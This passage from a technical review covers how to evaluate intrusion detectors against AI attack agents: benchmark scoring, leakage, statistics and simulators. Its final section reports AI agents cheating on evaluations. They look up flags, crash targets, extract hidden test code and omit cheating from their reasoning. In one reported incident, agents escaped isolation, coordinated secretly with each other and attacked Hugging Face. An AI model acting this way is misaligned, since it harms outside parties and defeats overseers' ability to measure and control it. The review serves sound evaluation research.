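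| Fixed addresses | Which machine belongs to the attacker | Change the addresses between runs, or remove them |
| The same attack tool | The tool's default settings | Hold out a tool, and use familiar tools for benign work too |
| The same range | Machine names, reset times or scripted users | Test on a different range |
| The same tasks or attack types | What those tasks look like | Hold out whole tasks and attack types |

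These precautions can change the result completely. Canale tested MalConv, a neural network that classifies programs from their raw bytes, and it caught 99.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. He then trained it without any harmless programs built with one set of Microsoft tools and tested it on those programs. MalConv gave many of them such high scores that it could no longer catch any malware at a false-positive rate of 1% or less. It had learned to recognise the tools that built the programs. A model that used file structure still caught 99.2% of the malware.

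New attack types caused a similar fall. Canale's complete system found 113 of the 128 attacks (88%) whose types he had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of the 81 (17%) whose types he added later, so the combined recall of 61% is a poor estimate for either group.

Canale also checked the simulation for shortcuts by testing how well identifiers, timing and event contents could each separate attacks from benign activity on their own. Identifiers gave an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing, while timing gave 0.63 and event contents gave 0.72. Timing's improvement over guessing is more than half that of the contents, so the leakage from timing deserves a closer look, although Canale considers it small.

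Language models may also have memorised a public dataset's labels, a risk that Lupinacci and colleagues could not rule out. *HIDBench* leaves dataset names and labels out of its prompts, but a model could still identify a well-known dataset from its machine names or file paths, so newly recorded attacks are a safer test.

Another good precaution is to pair attacks with benign activity that closely resembles them. *Detecting Shadow AI* includes harmless "twins" that differ from the agents only in the remote service they contact. Its detector found all 12 agents in most of five runs and flagged none of the nine benign workloads.

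The paper warns that these figures overstate the detector's performance, partly because the researchers had corrected it using its earlier errors on some of the same cases. The sample is also small. By the exact method the paper uses for its intervals, 12 successes in 12 cases are compatible with a recall as low as 74%, and no false alarms in nine cases is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 34%.

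### Asking a model to explain the attack

A detector that correctly flags a run can still give an analyst a false account of it. AuditBench tests whether language models can identify specific parts of an attack. In one task, the model judges whether an alert is real. In the other three, it looks for lateral movement (moving to another machine), persistence (a way to keep access) or data theft. To get credit in these three, it must identify facts such as the time of the action and the machine or file involved.

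The 25 laboratory scenarios consist of five for each task and five benign ones. The 26 OpTC scenarios consist of 16 attacks and ten benign periods. Five of the benign periods come from false alarms by an existing detector, which makes them especially useful because they resemble the cases an analyst would ask a model to review.

The table shows the summed results from both sources when the models read a condensed version of the logs. Each cell gives the number of attack instances found and the number of false alarms.

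| Task | Instances | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the alert real? | 10 | 10 found, 15 false | 7 found, 12 false | 10 found, 134 false |
| Lateral movement | 24 | 2 found, 3 false | 5 found, 12 false | 11 found, 45 false |
| Persistence | 9 | 5 found, 3 false | 7 found, 8 false | 8 found, 42 false |
| Data theft | 7 | 7 found, 3 false | 5 found, 4 false | 7 found, 37 false |

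Gemini 2.5 Pro missed few attacks outside lateral movement but raised many false alarms, while GPT-5 raised alarms less readily. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The paper's false-positive rates for the last three tasks look tiny because they are calculated over every line of the log. For example, on OpTC data theft, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 0.04%, but 22 of its 24 alarms were false.

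The researchers had refined their prompts after looking at false alarms from some of the laboratory scenarios, so the laboratory scores are less independent than the OpTC scores. They also found that changing the prompt or log format could raise one model's scores and lower another's, and they caution against using the benchmark for simple rankings.

At least four of the five tested models made the same mistake in 19 cases, and in 18 of these their explanations relied on suspicious names of files, programs or tasks. For example, the models took a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as evidence of an attack. Four of the 19 cases involved activity that a security team might reasonably want to investigate, although OpTC labels it benign.

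AuditBench also grades explanations when the model has found a real attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a reference description from the researchers' notes and the relevant ATT&CK entry, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores the explanation against it from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 3.79 for judging alerts to 4.64 for lateral movement.

Missed attacks receive no explanation score, so a model can score well on explanations while finding few attacks. Llama 4 Maverick scored 5.00 for data theft, although it found only one of the five laboratory cases from the condensed logs. The grading is also approximate. On 30 explanations, two researchers agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of only 0.41, and the grading model agreed with their consensus at 0.58. Their scores were nearly always within one point of each other, so large differences in score are more trustworthy than small ones.

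An explanation should also point to evidence that supports it. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 370 investigations with different combinations of available logs. It counted only attack actions that the available logs could establish, so it did not penalize models for missing telemetry. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of these actions, but the records they cited in their reports supported only 25.0%. A single score for the final report would not show how much evidence the models found but did not cite.

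### How CyberClear grades partly correct answers

*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI system can reconstruct a complete attack from the defender's logs without a starting clue. The benchmark has 450 cases, 318 with one attack step and 132 with several. For each case, the system produces a provenance graph, which shows how processes, files, accounts and network connections relate to each other and includes a timeline of the attack.

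Claude Opus 4.8 produced the reference graphs from the attackers' logs in two public datasets. GPT-4o checked them against those logs, and human experts then reviewed them. Another model, GLM-5.2, grades the answers. It gives each attack step a score from 0 to 100:

- Above 80: the actor, action, target and overall meaning are correct.
- 61–80: a secondary detail is missing.
- 41–60: the event is recognisable, but an essential part is missing or wrong.
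- 21–40: only the broad action is correct.
- 1–20: the answer conflicts with the reference or barely resembles it.
- 0: the step is missing.

For attacks with several steps, the "Loose" score is the average of the step scores divided by 100, regardless of the order of the steps. The "Strict" score is K/N, where N is the number of steps in the reference and K is the number of fully correct steps before the first error. An answer that gets all N steps right but adds U invented steps at the end scores 2N / (2N + U) instead.

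In the three-machine network, the four reference steps could be finding the web server, breaking into it, finding the password and reading the table.

| Investigator's answer | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| All four steps correct and in order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Password step missing | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| First step scores 80, the rest are correct | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| All four correct, with two invented steps at the end | 1.00 | 0.80 |

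The third answer would be useful to almost any analyst, yet its Strict score is zero because of one secondary detail at the start. The Loose score is too lenient because invented steps do not reduce it, so evaluators should read the two scores together.

A "Detail" score penalises unsupported items. It compares entities, relationships and attributes, weighted 35%, 45% and 20%. Partial matches earn 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25 credit. The score for each category is twice the total credit divided by the combined number of items in the two graphs, so an unsupported item increases the denominator without earning credit. A separate "Scenario" score covers the overall story.

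The researchers' own system, CyberProvenance, tries to reproduce the suspected attack in an isolated network and revises its answer if the results do not fit. With the model GPT-5.6 Terra, it scored 0.89 on single-step attacks. On multi-step attacks, its Loose score was 0.74 and its Strict score was 0.63. Without the reproduction stage, the Strict score fell to 0.55, which is good evidence that this stage helps.

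Chen and colleagues compared the grading model's scores with those of two experts and found correlations of about 0.94 on all five measures. These correlations show that the model and the experts ranked the answers similarly, but they would be just as high if the model scored every answer 0.1 too high. The average difference between the model's scores and the experts' would reveal such a bias.

CyberClear also has no benign cases, so it can't show whether a system reports attacks in logs that contain none. Its scores therefore need to be read alongside those from a false-alarm test such as AuditBench's.

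### What another team needs for a comparison

A percentage on its own is rarely enough to compare two detectors. A useful report includes:

- **Counts:** the scoring unit, the rule for matching an alert to an attack, and the numbers of true and false positives and negatives.
- **Test data:** the number of separate attack runs, attack types and tools, the amount of benign activity, the available logs, and the version of the labels.
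- **Uncertainty and base rate:** intervals for recall and the false-positive rate, and precision at several plausible base rates.
- **Threshold and workload:** how the researchers chose the threshold, on which data, and how many alarms and cases a day it produces.
- **Time:** the share of successful attack runs in which the defender received an alert before the attacker reached the goal.
- **Separation:** what the training and test sets have in common, and which test cases the researchers used to correct the detector or its prompt.
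- **Language-model settings:** the model version, prompt, chunk size and number of repeated runs, and how closely any grading model agrees with people.

Publishing the detector's score and time for every item would let another team group the alerts differently or choose another threshold. AuditBench released its labels, code, and all model inputs and outputs, so a team that considers the four ambiguous OpTC cases suspicious can relabel them and recalculate the results without rerunning the models.

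## How a learned attacker changes the test data

A scripted attack sends the same commands in the same order each time, so an evaluator can run it against two detectors and attribute any difference in the results to the detectors. A learned attacker, such as a language-model agent, chooses each step based on what it has seen so far. If a password fails, it may try another one, move to a different machine or give up. Two runs of the same agent can leave different traces, and a defender's response can change the rest of an attack.

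A detection rate therefore belongs to a combination of an attacker A, an environment E and a detector D. It is an expectation, meaning an average over all the runs that this combination could produce, weighted by how likely each run is:

detection rate(A, E, D) = Σ P(run | A, E, D) × d(run)

Here d(run) is 1 if D detects the run and 0 if it does not. If the detector can respond to what it observes, it also affects which runs occur.

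### When the detector changes the attack

Suppose an evaluator records runs while detector D₀ guards the network, and later feeds the logs to a new detector, D₁. The result is an estimate of

Σ P(run | A, E, D₀) × d₁(run)

but a company that installs D₁ will experience

Σ P(run | A, E, D₁) × d₁(run)

If both detectors only watch, the probabilities are the same and the recorded logs give a fair estimate. But if either one locks accounts or disconnects machines, the probabilities can differ, and the estimate may be wrong no matter how many runs the evaluator recorded.

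Suppose D₁ flags the agent's database login in 80% of the recorded runs on the three-machine network. Judging by these runs, D₁ would prevent 80% of the thefts if it also locked the account at once. But a live agent that is locked out can look for another copy of the customer table. If it finds a backup on the web server in half of those cases, D₁ prevents only 40% of the thefts (0.8 × 0.5).

If nobody responded to the attack during the recorded runs, the logs still correctly show when D₁ would raise its first alert, because D₁ changes nothing before that point. This assumes that the agent can't tell that D₁ is installed. We can only guess what the agent would have done after that alert. Logs from a network where D₀ blocked attacks are less useful, because the recorded attacks stop or change course where D₀ intervened.

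Some test environments include these reactions on purpose. In CAGE 4, a simulated exercise with several attackers and defenders, the defenders restore machines, isolate parts of the network and place decoys. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) points out that these responses force the attacker to change its strategy during the attack.

### Recorded logs and live runs

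Recorded logs are cheap to reuse and give every detector the same evidence. Live runs are expensive because the attacker has to run again each time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 on Zero Energy. At those medians, testing two detectors with 20 runs each would take 616 hours of range time and cost $6,720 for the model alone.

Live results also vary by chance. Suppose one detector catches 16 of its 20 live runs and the other catches 12 of its own 20. If the detectors were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). On recorded logs, the evaluator can at least see which runs one detector caught and the other missed.

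A workable approach is to use both. Developers can use a fixed set of recorded runs, with carefully checked labels, for regression tests, which they run after every change to the detector to check whether the change has broken something that used to work. They will also tune the detector to this set over time, so the score on it should not be the main result.

The main result should come from fresh runs, after the developers have stopped changing the detector. The evaluator restores the network before each run and randomly assigns runs to the old detector, the new one, or a version that monitors without intervening. The monitor-only runs show how far the agent gets without interference, like the nightly undefended run in ADS-24. After publishing the result, the evaluator can add these runs to the fixed set.

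If the evaluator can't do 20 fresh runs for each detector, they can save the state of the machines and the agent's conversation at the first alert. They can then run several continuations from that point, some with the detector's response and some without, to measure the effect of the response without repeating the early steps. These continuations share a beginning, though, so they provide less information than the same number of separate runs.

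### Twenty runs are not a thousand tests

The events in a single run are also not independent, because they come from one agent pursuing one plan. A detector that misses the agent's first database query will probably miss the next ten, so an evaluator who treats each event as a separate test will be too confident in the result.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. Score each attack event as 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if it doesn't. Let σ² be the variance of these scores and ρ the correlation between two events from the same run. For a run with m events, the variance of the total score is

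mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

With independent events it would be only mσ². Dividing the first by the second gives

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 20 runs of 50 events and a correlation of 0.3 within each run, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3, or 15.7. The 1,000 events carry as much information as 1,000 / 15.7, or about 64, independent events. If the detector flags 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 if all 1,000 events were independent.

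Recording more events from the same 20 runs barely helps, because with this correlation they can never be equivalent to more than 20 / 0.3, or about 67, independent events. Spreading the same 1,000 events over 40 runs of 25 lowers the design effect to 8.2 and raises the effective number of events to about 122.

The correlation is rarely known in advance, and 20 runs give only a rough estimate of it. Runs also differ in length, but the formula assumes equal lengths. A simple alternative is to draw whole runs at random, with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results then reflects the differences between runs.

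Correlation also affects how much a defender gains from an agent's repeated attempts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that every extra attempt is another opportunity to catch the attacker. If a detector has an independent 20% chance of noticing each of ten attempts, it has an 89% chance of noticing at least one. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, so that it notices all ten or none, the chance stays at 20%.

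Runs can also be related to each other because they share a model or harness, so a thousand runs of one model are still a sample of one model. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) asked whether detectors that still recognise slightly altered versions of known attacks are also better at detecting new kinds. He tested four detectors, each trained five times from different random seeds. Treating the 20 results as independent would have given a p-value below 0.001, which looks like strong evidence. Using one average for each detector gave 0.21, which is hardly any evidence.

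### How datasets of agent attacks age

Developers can change an attack agent's model, harness or prompt within weeks. Pasquini and colleagues can identify models and harnesses only because each behaves differently, so new ones should leave somewhat different traces. An old detector will not necessarily perform worse on these traces, since it may not rely on what changed. The only way to find out is to test it on new agents.

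A dataset should record the exact model version, harness version and prompt of every run, so that an evaluator can change one of them at a time. If a detector's recall falls when the model changes but the harness and prompt stay the same, the new model is the likely cause. Without this control, a comparison of this year's agents with last year's would mix the effects of all three with changes in the network.

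Normal traffic also changes over time. Zaro trained three detectors on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic in a recording that covers only five days, and tested them on the latest 30%. He had set the alarm threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, but the rate on the later traffic was between 1.4% and 1.6%. A security team would have received about 50% more false alarms than it expected.

### Leaving out a model, a harness or an attack family

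Developers can estimate how a detector will cope with future agents by hiding part of the current data from it during training.

| Left out of training | Still in training | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Other models in the same harnesses | Dependence on one model's habits |
| One harness | The same models in other harnesses | Dependence on a harness's default tools and timing |
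| One attack family | The same models and harnesses, with other attacks | Ability to recognise a new kind of attack |

The first two tests require each model to run in several harnesses. If a model appears in only one harness, leaving out that harness also removes the model, and either could have caused a fall in recall. ANT's five combinations of model and harness are too few to separate the two effects properly.

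The test set also needs benign runs by the model or harness that was left out. Otherwise, a detector could get perfect recall by flagging everything unfamiliar, and it would later raise an alarm whenever employees installed a new AI tool. Abbasi and colleagues list the changes that researchers have used to test detectors of hijacked agents. To test one detector, Praetor, researchers replaced 20% of the tools, but only in benign traffic, so the test measures false alarms but not whether Praetor catches attacks through new tools. Abbasi and colleagues list no such test for another detector, SentinelAgent.

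Zaro's main experiment tested detectors on attack families left out of their training data. He used the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 by Liu, Engelen and colleagues and removed almost 385,000 flows, nearly all of them exact duplicates. He trained two detectors based on decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks (a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer). When the training data included all the attack families, the detectors caught at least 99.9% of attack flows at a false-positive rate of about 1%. He then removed one family at a time, retrained each detector, and tested it on the missing family.

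| Missing family | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, one source | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Denial of service, many sources | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
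| Web attack | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

All four detectors recognised denial-of-service attacks from many sources, probably because they had trained on single-source attacks. But the neural networks caught only about 4% of single-source attacks after training on many-source ones. Training on a similar attack does not guarantee detection, so evaluators should publish the result for each attack family along with the average.

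Detection rates also varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest caught over 80% of port-scan flows with two seeds and about a quarter with the other three. A developer who trained either detector only once could have reached very different conclusions about these attack families depending on the seed.

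AUROC can make the same results look much better. XGBoost's AUROC for unseen port scans was 0.949, although it caught only 10% of them at the chosen threshold. It usually scored a port scan above an ordinary benign flow, but usually not above the 1% of benign flows it scored highest. A 1% false-positive rate is already high, because in this dataset it would produce over 14,000 false alarms from about 1.4 million distinct benign flows.

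Zaro had planned to use altered copies of known attacks to test how well the detectors caught new ones. Within the range of changes he considered realistic, the detectors still caught at least 90.9% of the altered copies on average, so this test would have greatly overestimated their performance on new attack families.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI agents because the attacks date from 2017 and no language model chose their steps. Zaro draws no conclusions about botnets or web attacks because he had so few test flows for them, and he did not try to keep all flows from one attack session in the same set. On a second dataset from the same institute, average detection of missing families was higher for the tree-based detectors, at 83.3% and 71.0%, but only 28.5% for the 1D-CNN. The size of the fall therefore depends heavily on the data, and measuring it for agent attacks would require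 repeating the test with them.

*ShieldNet* (2026) reports better results for a network detector of attacks hidden in the tools that AI agents use. It says the detector kept a high recall and few false alarms on attack techniques absent from its training, and attributes this to learning what benign traffic looks like. But in Zaro's experiment, two detectors trained only on benign traffic caught just 10.5% and 4.6% of attack flows on average. ShieldNet's task may have been easier, because traffic from a limited set of agent tools is probably more uniform than traffic from a whole office.

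### Attackers trained in simulators

Some learned attackers are reinforcement learning agents rather than language models. Such an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more reward. This can take millions of attempts, far too many for a real network, so researchers usually train these agents in a simulator.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes CybORG (the Cyber Operations Research Gym), one of the best-known simulators, and the public CAGE challenges built on it. The challenges focus on training defenders. In CAGE 2, for instance, the attacker follows one of three fixed strategies, including doing nothing (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022). MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2, can also train attackers (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, *CybORG++*, 2024).

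A simulator stores the state of the network as variables. When the agent "attacks" a machine, the simulator changes a value to show that the attacker controls it. An emulator runs real operating systems and attack tools on virtual machines. A detector that reads network traffic or system logs needs an emulator or a real network, because changing a variable produces no traffic or logs.

An agent learns whatever earns a reward in the simulator, including ways to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Emerson and colleagues found several such mistakes in CAGE 2. Some attacks did not work on machines that should have been vulnerable, and the reward calculation reliably counted only certain kinds of break-in. A defender could therefore learn to ignore other kinds without losing reward. An attacker given the opposite reward would have no incentive to use those other kinds, even if they would work on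 a real network.

The developers fixed two bugs in August 2022, after the competition had closed. One had made an attack fail on two particular machines, and the other had shown the defender every machine as already scanned at the start. The winning agent had achieved its best scores with both bugs present, so *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) retrained it on the corrected version before using it for comparison. Anyone who publishes data from such an agent should state which version of the simulator it was trained on.

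Even a simulator without bugs contains arbitrary rules. In CybORG, for example, the attacker and defender take turns, which real ones do not. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, trained defenders in MiniCAGE, where the best possible score is zero. Defenders that always moved first in training scored −17.2 when they moved first in testing and −72.7 when the attacker did. Defenders trained against an attacker that heads straight for the main server scored −19.0 against it and −104.1 against one that tries to take over the whole network. These defenders had learned the details of their training environment, and there is no obvious reason why attackers would not do the same.

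The same paper provides direct evidence about one learned attacker, SQIRL, which searches web applications for SQL injection flaws. SQIRL found 88.5% of the flaws in applications that did not filter dangerous input, but 41.1% in applications that did. A version trained only on applications without filtering scored 88.7% and 29.8%, so a test without filtering would not have shown that this version was worse.

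In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) translated the observations and actions of two simulators into a shared format, then moved attack agents from one to the other without retraining them. One agent won 99.1% of its attacks in the simulator where it had trained and 47.4% in a similar one, compared with 0.2% for random actions. With an extra step that made the two simulators' data more alike, the rates were 60.5% and 45.2%. Saika and colleagues emphasise that this step narrowed the gap by 70%, but the gap narrowed because the agent did worse in its original simulator, and its performance in the new one did not improve.

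In a third simulator that differed more from the first, adding the extra step to translation raised the success rate from 0% to 100% in 20 attempts. Whether translation alone is enough therefore depends on the simulator.

Results from emulated networks are mixed:

- **CybORG:** the original tests used three machines in a line, and about a third of the attempts to transfer agents from simulation to emulation failed, according to *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023).
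- **CyGIL:** Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built a simulator automatically from data recorded on an emulated network, and report that agents trained in it worked fully when they returned to that network. Training took minutes instead of days, as the same team reports in *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023).
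- **NASim:** Saika and colleagues compared how often agents used each of five types of action, but left full tests on the emulated network for later.

CyGIL's success is encouraging, but the agents attacked the same network the simulator was built from, which is easier than attacking an unfamiliar one. The team's later paper on changed networks, *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), calls its results preliminary.

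The NASim comparison is weak evidence of transfer because it measures how closely two agents' mixes of actions match, and an agent can use the right proportion of scans and break-ins and still choose the wrong machines. A score of zero means the mixes are identical. Compared with an agent built for NASim, the translated agents scored 0.085 and 0.087, while the untranslated agent, which recorded no wins, scored 0.111. Saika and colleagues acknowledge that real networks add obstacles, such as attacks that do not fit the installed software version and results that arrive late.

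Such habits can also distort the data that detectors learn from. Suppose a simulator does not penalize scanning, so the agent learns to scan every machine before each step. On an emulated network, that agent would produce many scans, and a detector trained on its traffic might rely entirely on them. The detector would then miss an attacker that had learned to scan less under different rules.

### Will agents leave stable signatures?

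A signature is a pattern defenders can use to recognise an attack, such as a particular file, command or sequence of actions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the signatures of attack agents to be harder to find and shorter-lived than those of conventional attacks. Defenders learn patterns by seeing them repeatedly, and an agent that writes new code and changes its tactics for each target may not repeat itself often enough. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also point out that new models and harnesses will keep changing whatever patterns exist.

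Their argument is plausible, but it is a forecast. They also acknowledge that early research has found some detectable signatures.

Most existing measurements show regular behaviour. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites one method with an F1 score of 0.866 for identifying which agent produced encrypted traffic, and another with a balanced accuracy (the average recall across models) of 97.7% for identifying the model. These studies concern agents in general, not attacks. The methods also need training for each agent and each model provider, so the next release could make them out of date.

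Attack agents can also be noisy, like those that repeatedly set off honeypots in AgentCyberRange. That noise helps a defender notice an attack but does not necessarily identify the attacker as an AI. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an experiment in which 130 human security professionals attacked a network containing decoys and aimed 52% of their commands at the decoys.

Much of the disagreement disappears when people specify what they mean by "signature". The exact wording of an agent's commands can change with every run. A harness's default settings will probably last until its developers change them. Some steps are hard for any attacker to avoid, such as connecting to the machine that holds the data. Patterns that depend more on what an attack requires should last longer, but they are also more likely to occur in ordinary work.

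In 2025, Google's security researchers documented malware that asks a language model to rewrite its code every hour. A signature based on the code would stop matching within the hour, but the program would keep calling the model. *Detecting Shadow AI* proposes, but does not test, a rule that looks for a program contacting a model provider and then opening a command shell. Legitimate coding assistants do this too, so the rule would need a list of approved programs. It would also miss an agent that runs on the attacker's own computer.

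There is therefore good evidence that agents behave regularly within a known model and harness, but the claim that their signatures will expire quickly remains untested. Researchers could test it by choosing signatures from current runs, keeping them unchanged, and measuring their recall and false-positive rate on new agents every few months. The test should also include human attackers, because Mittelsteadt and colleagues compare agents with conventional attackers. An experiment like PWNJUTSU, in which 22 people attacked identical copies of one network, would show how much human attackers vary on the same targets.

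## Agents that cheat, recognise the test or leave its scope

An agent that adapts to a network and its defenders can also adapt to the evaluation. It may have the answer before it starts, find a way to pass without attacking, recognise that it is in a test, or attack a system outside the exercise. Each of these faults distorts the score differently and leaves different evidence, although people often call them all "cheating".

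| Fault | Effect on the attack score | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent remembers the answer from its training data | Too high | It submits an old flag after the evaluator has changed it, or does much better on published tasks than on new ones |
| The agent gets the answer without performing the attack | Too high if the attempt passes; possibly too low if the evaluator counts it as a failure | Searches, copied solutions or tampering in the transcript |
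| The agent recognises the test and changes its behaviour | Either direction | Different behaviour in two versions of a task that differ only in how artificial they look |
| The agent acts on systems outside its scope | Too high if the detour helped; too low if it wasted time | Connections to systems that are not on the authorised list |

One run can contain several of these faults. If an agent in the three-machine network breaks into the evaluator's computer and copies the canary, it has left its scope and also passed without performing the attack. If it breaks into the company's email provider to steal the database password and then uses that password to read the customer table, it has left its scope but did read the table.

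### Answers from memory and from the internet

A task is contaminated when the agent has access to its solution. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts for agents that had looked up solutions or exploited weaknesses in the scoring. On Cybench, agents searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs, and at least 0.3% of runs passed this way. On CAISI's internal CVE-Bench, agents crashed the target server by overloading it instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and at least 4.8% of runs passed this way.

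These percentages look small because they are shares of all runs. If an agent passed 20% of its runs, a 4.8% cheating rate would mean that nearly a quarter of its passes came from cheating. For a detector, the runs that crashed the server still contain an attack, but they need a different technique label.

Remembered answers are harder to detect than looked-up ones because the transcript contains no search. An evaluator can change the flag, disconnect the internet and see whether the agent submits the old flag. An agent that does so almost certainly remembered it, but one that doesn't may still remember the method. Comparing the agent's performance on published and newly written tasks can reveal this, provided the two sets are equally difficult, which is hard to establish.

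### What counts as cheating

Evaluators define cheating differently, so the cheating rates they report are not comparable. CAISI's definition, from Hamin and Edelman, covers only cases in which the agent solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also counts failed attempts if the agent goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. An agent that tries to attack the scoring software and fails has therefore cheated by AISI's definition but not by CAISI's.

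AISI used a language model to look for cheating in the transcripts of its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

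More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss some cases. The researchers estimated how many it misses by testing it on examples that people had found by hand, but those examples probably include few of the cases that are hardest for people to notice.

Asking the agents what they had done could not replace reading the transcripts, because they did not reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Models also often did not mention the cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes while it works, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

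AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them.

### One model, three time horizons

Once an evaluator finds cheating, someone has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which here means the length of task that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The result therefore does not measure attack skill.

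GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
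| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though both use the same model and transcripts. Under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

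Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% (3/10) if cheating counts as failure, 80% (8/10) if it counts as success, and 60% (3/5) if the five tasks it cheated on are excluded.

The agent's honest success rate on these ten tasks must lie between 30%, if it could have solved none of the five tasks it cheated on, and 80%, if it could have solved all of them. The 60% figure would be a good estimate if the agent cheated at random, but if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks will be easier than the full set. In METR's case, discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

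METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This is reasonable, but rests on evidence from outside the test. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so under the usual rule a different prompt could change the horizon without changing the model's skill.

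### The Hugging Face incident

The following month, cheating spoiled an evaluation of cyber skills and harmed an outside company. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

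OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

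The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The investigators sorted the entries, identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages, and then traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.

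To find out how much was missing, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, the 3/n rule would support only a lower bound of about 97%. Most transcripts also had small gaps, so the investigators estimate that they hold a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

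From the published description of ExploitGym, the agents had come to believe that a second scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for benchmark answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents already knew how to calculate their flags and that many were confident their tasks were impossible.

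OpenAI had not set up such a scorer. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, and the evaluation would have recorded successful attacks that never took place.

The inference about motive draws on the agents' messages and chains of thought, so it is stronger than a guess from their actions alone. But the investigators could read only a small part of the material, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They were confident about the broad events but less sure of their overall understanding than in simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

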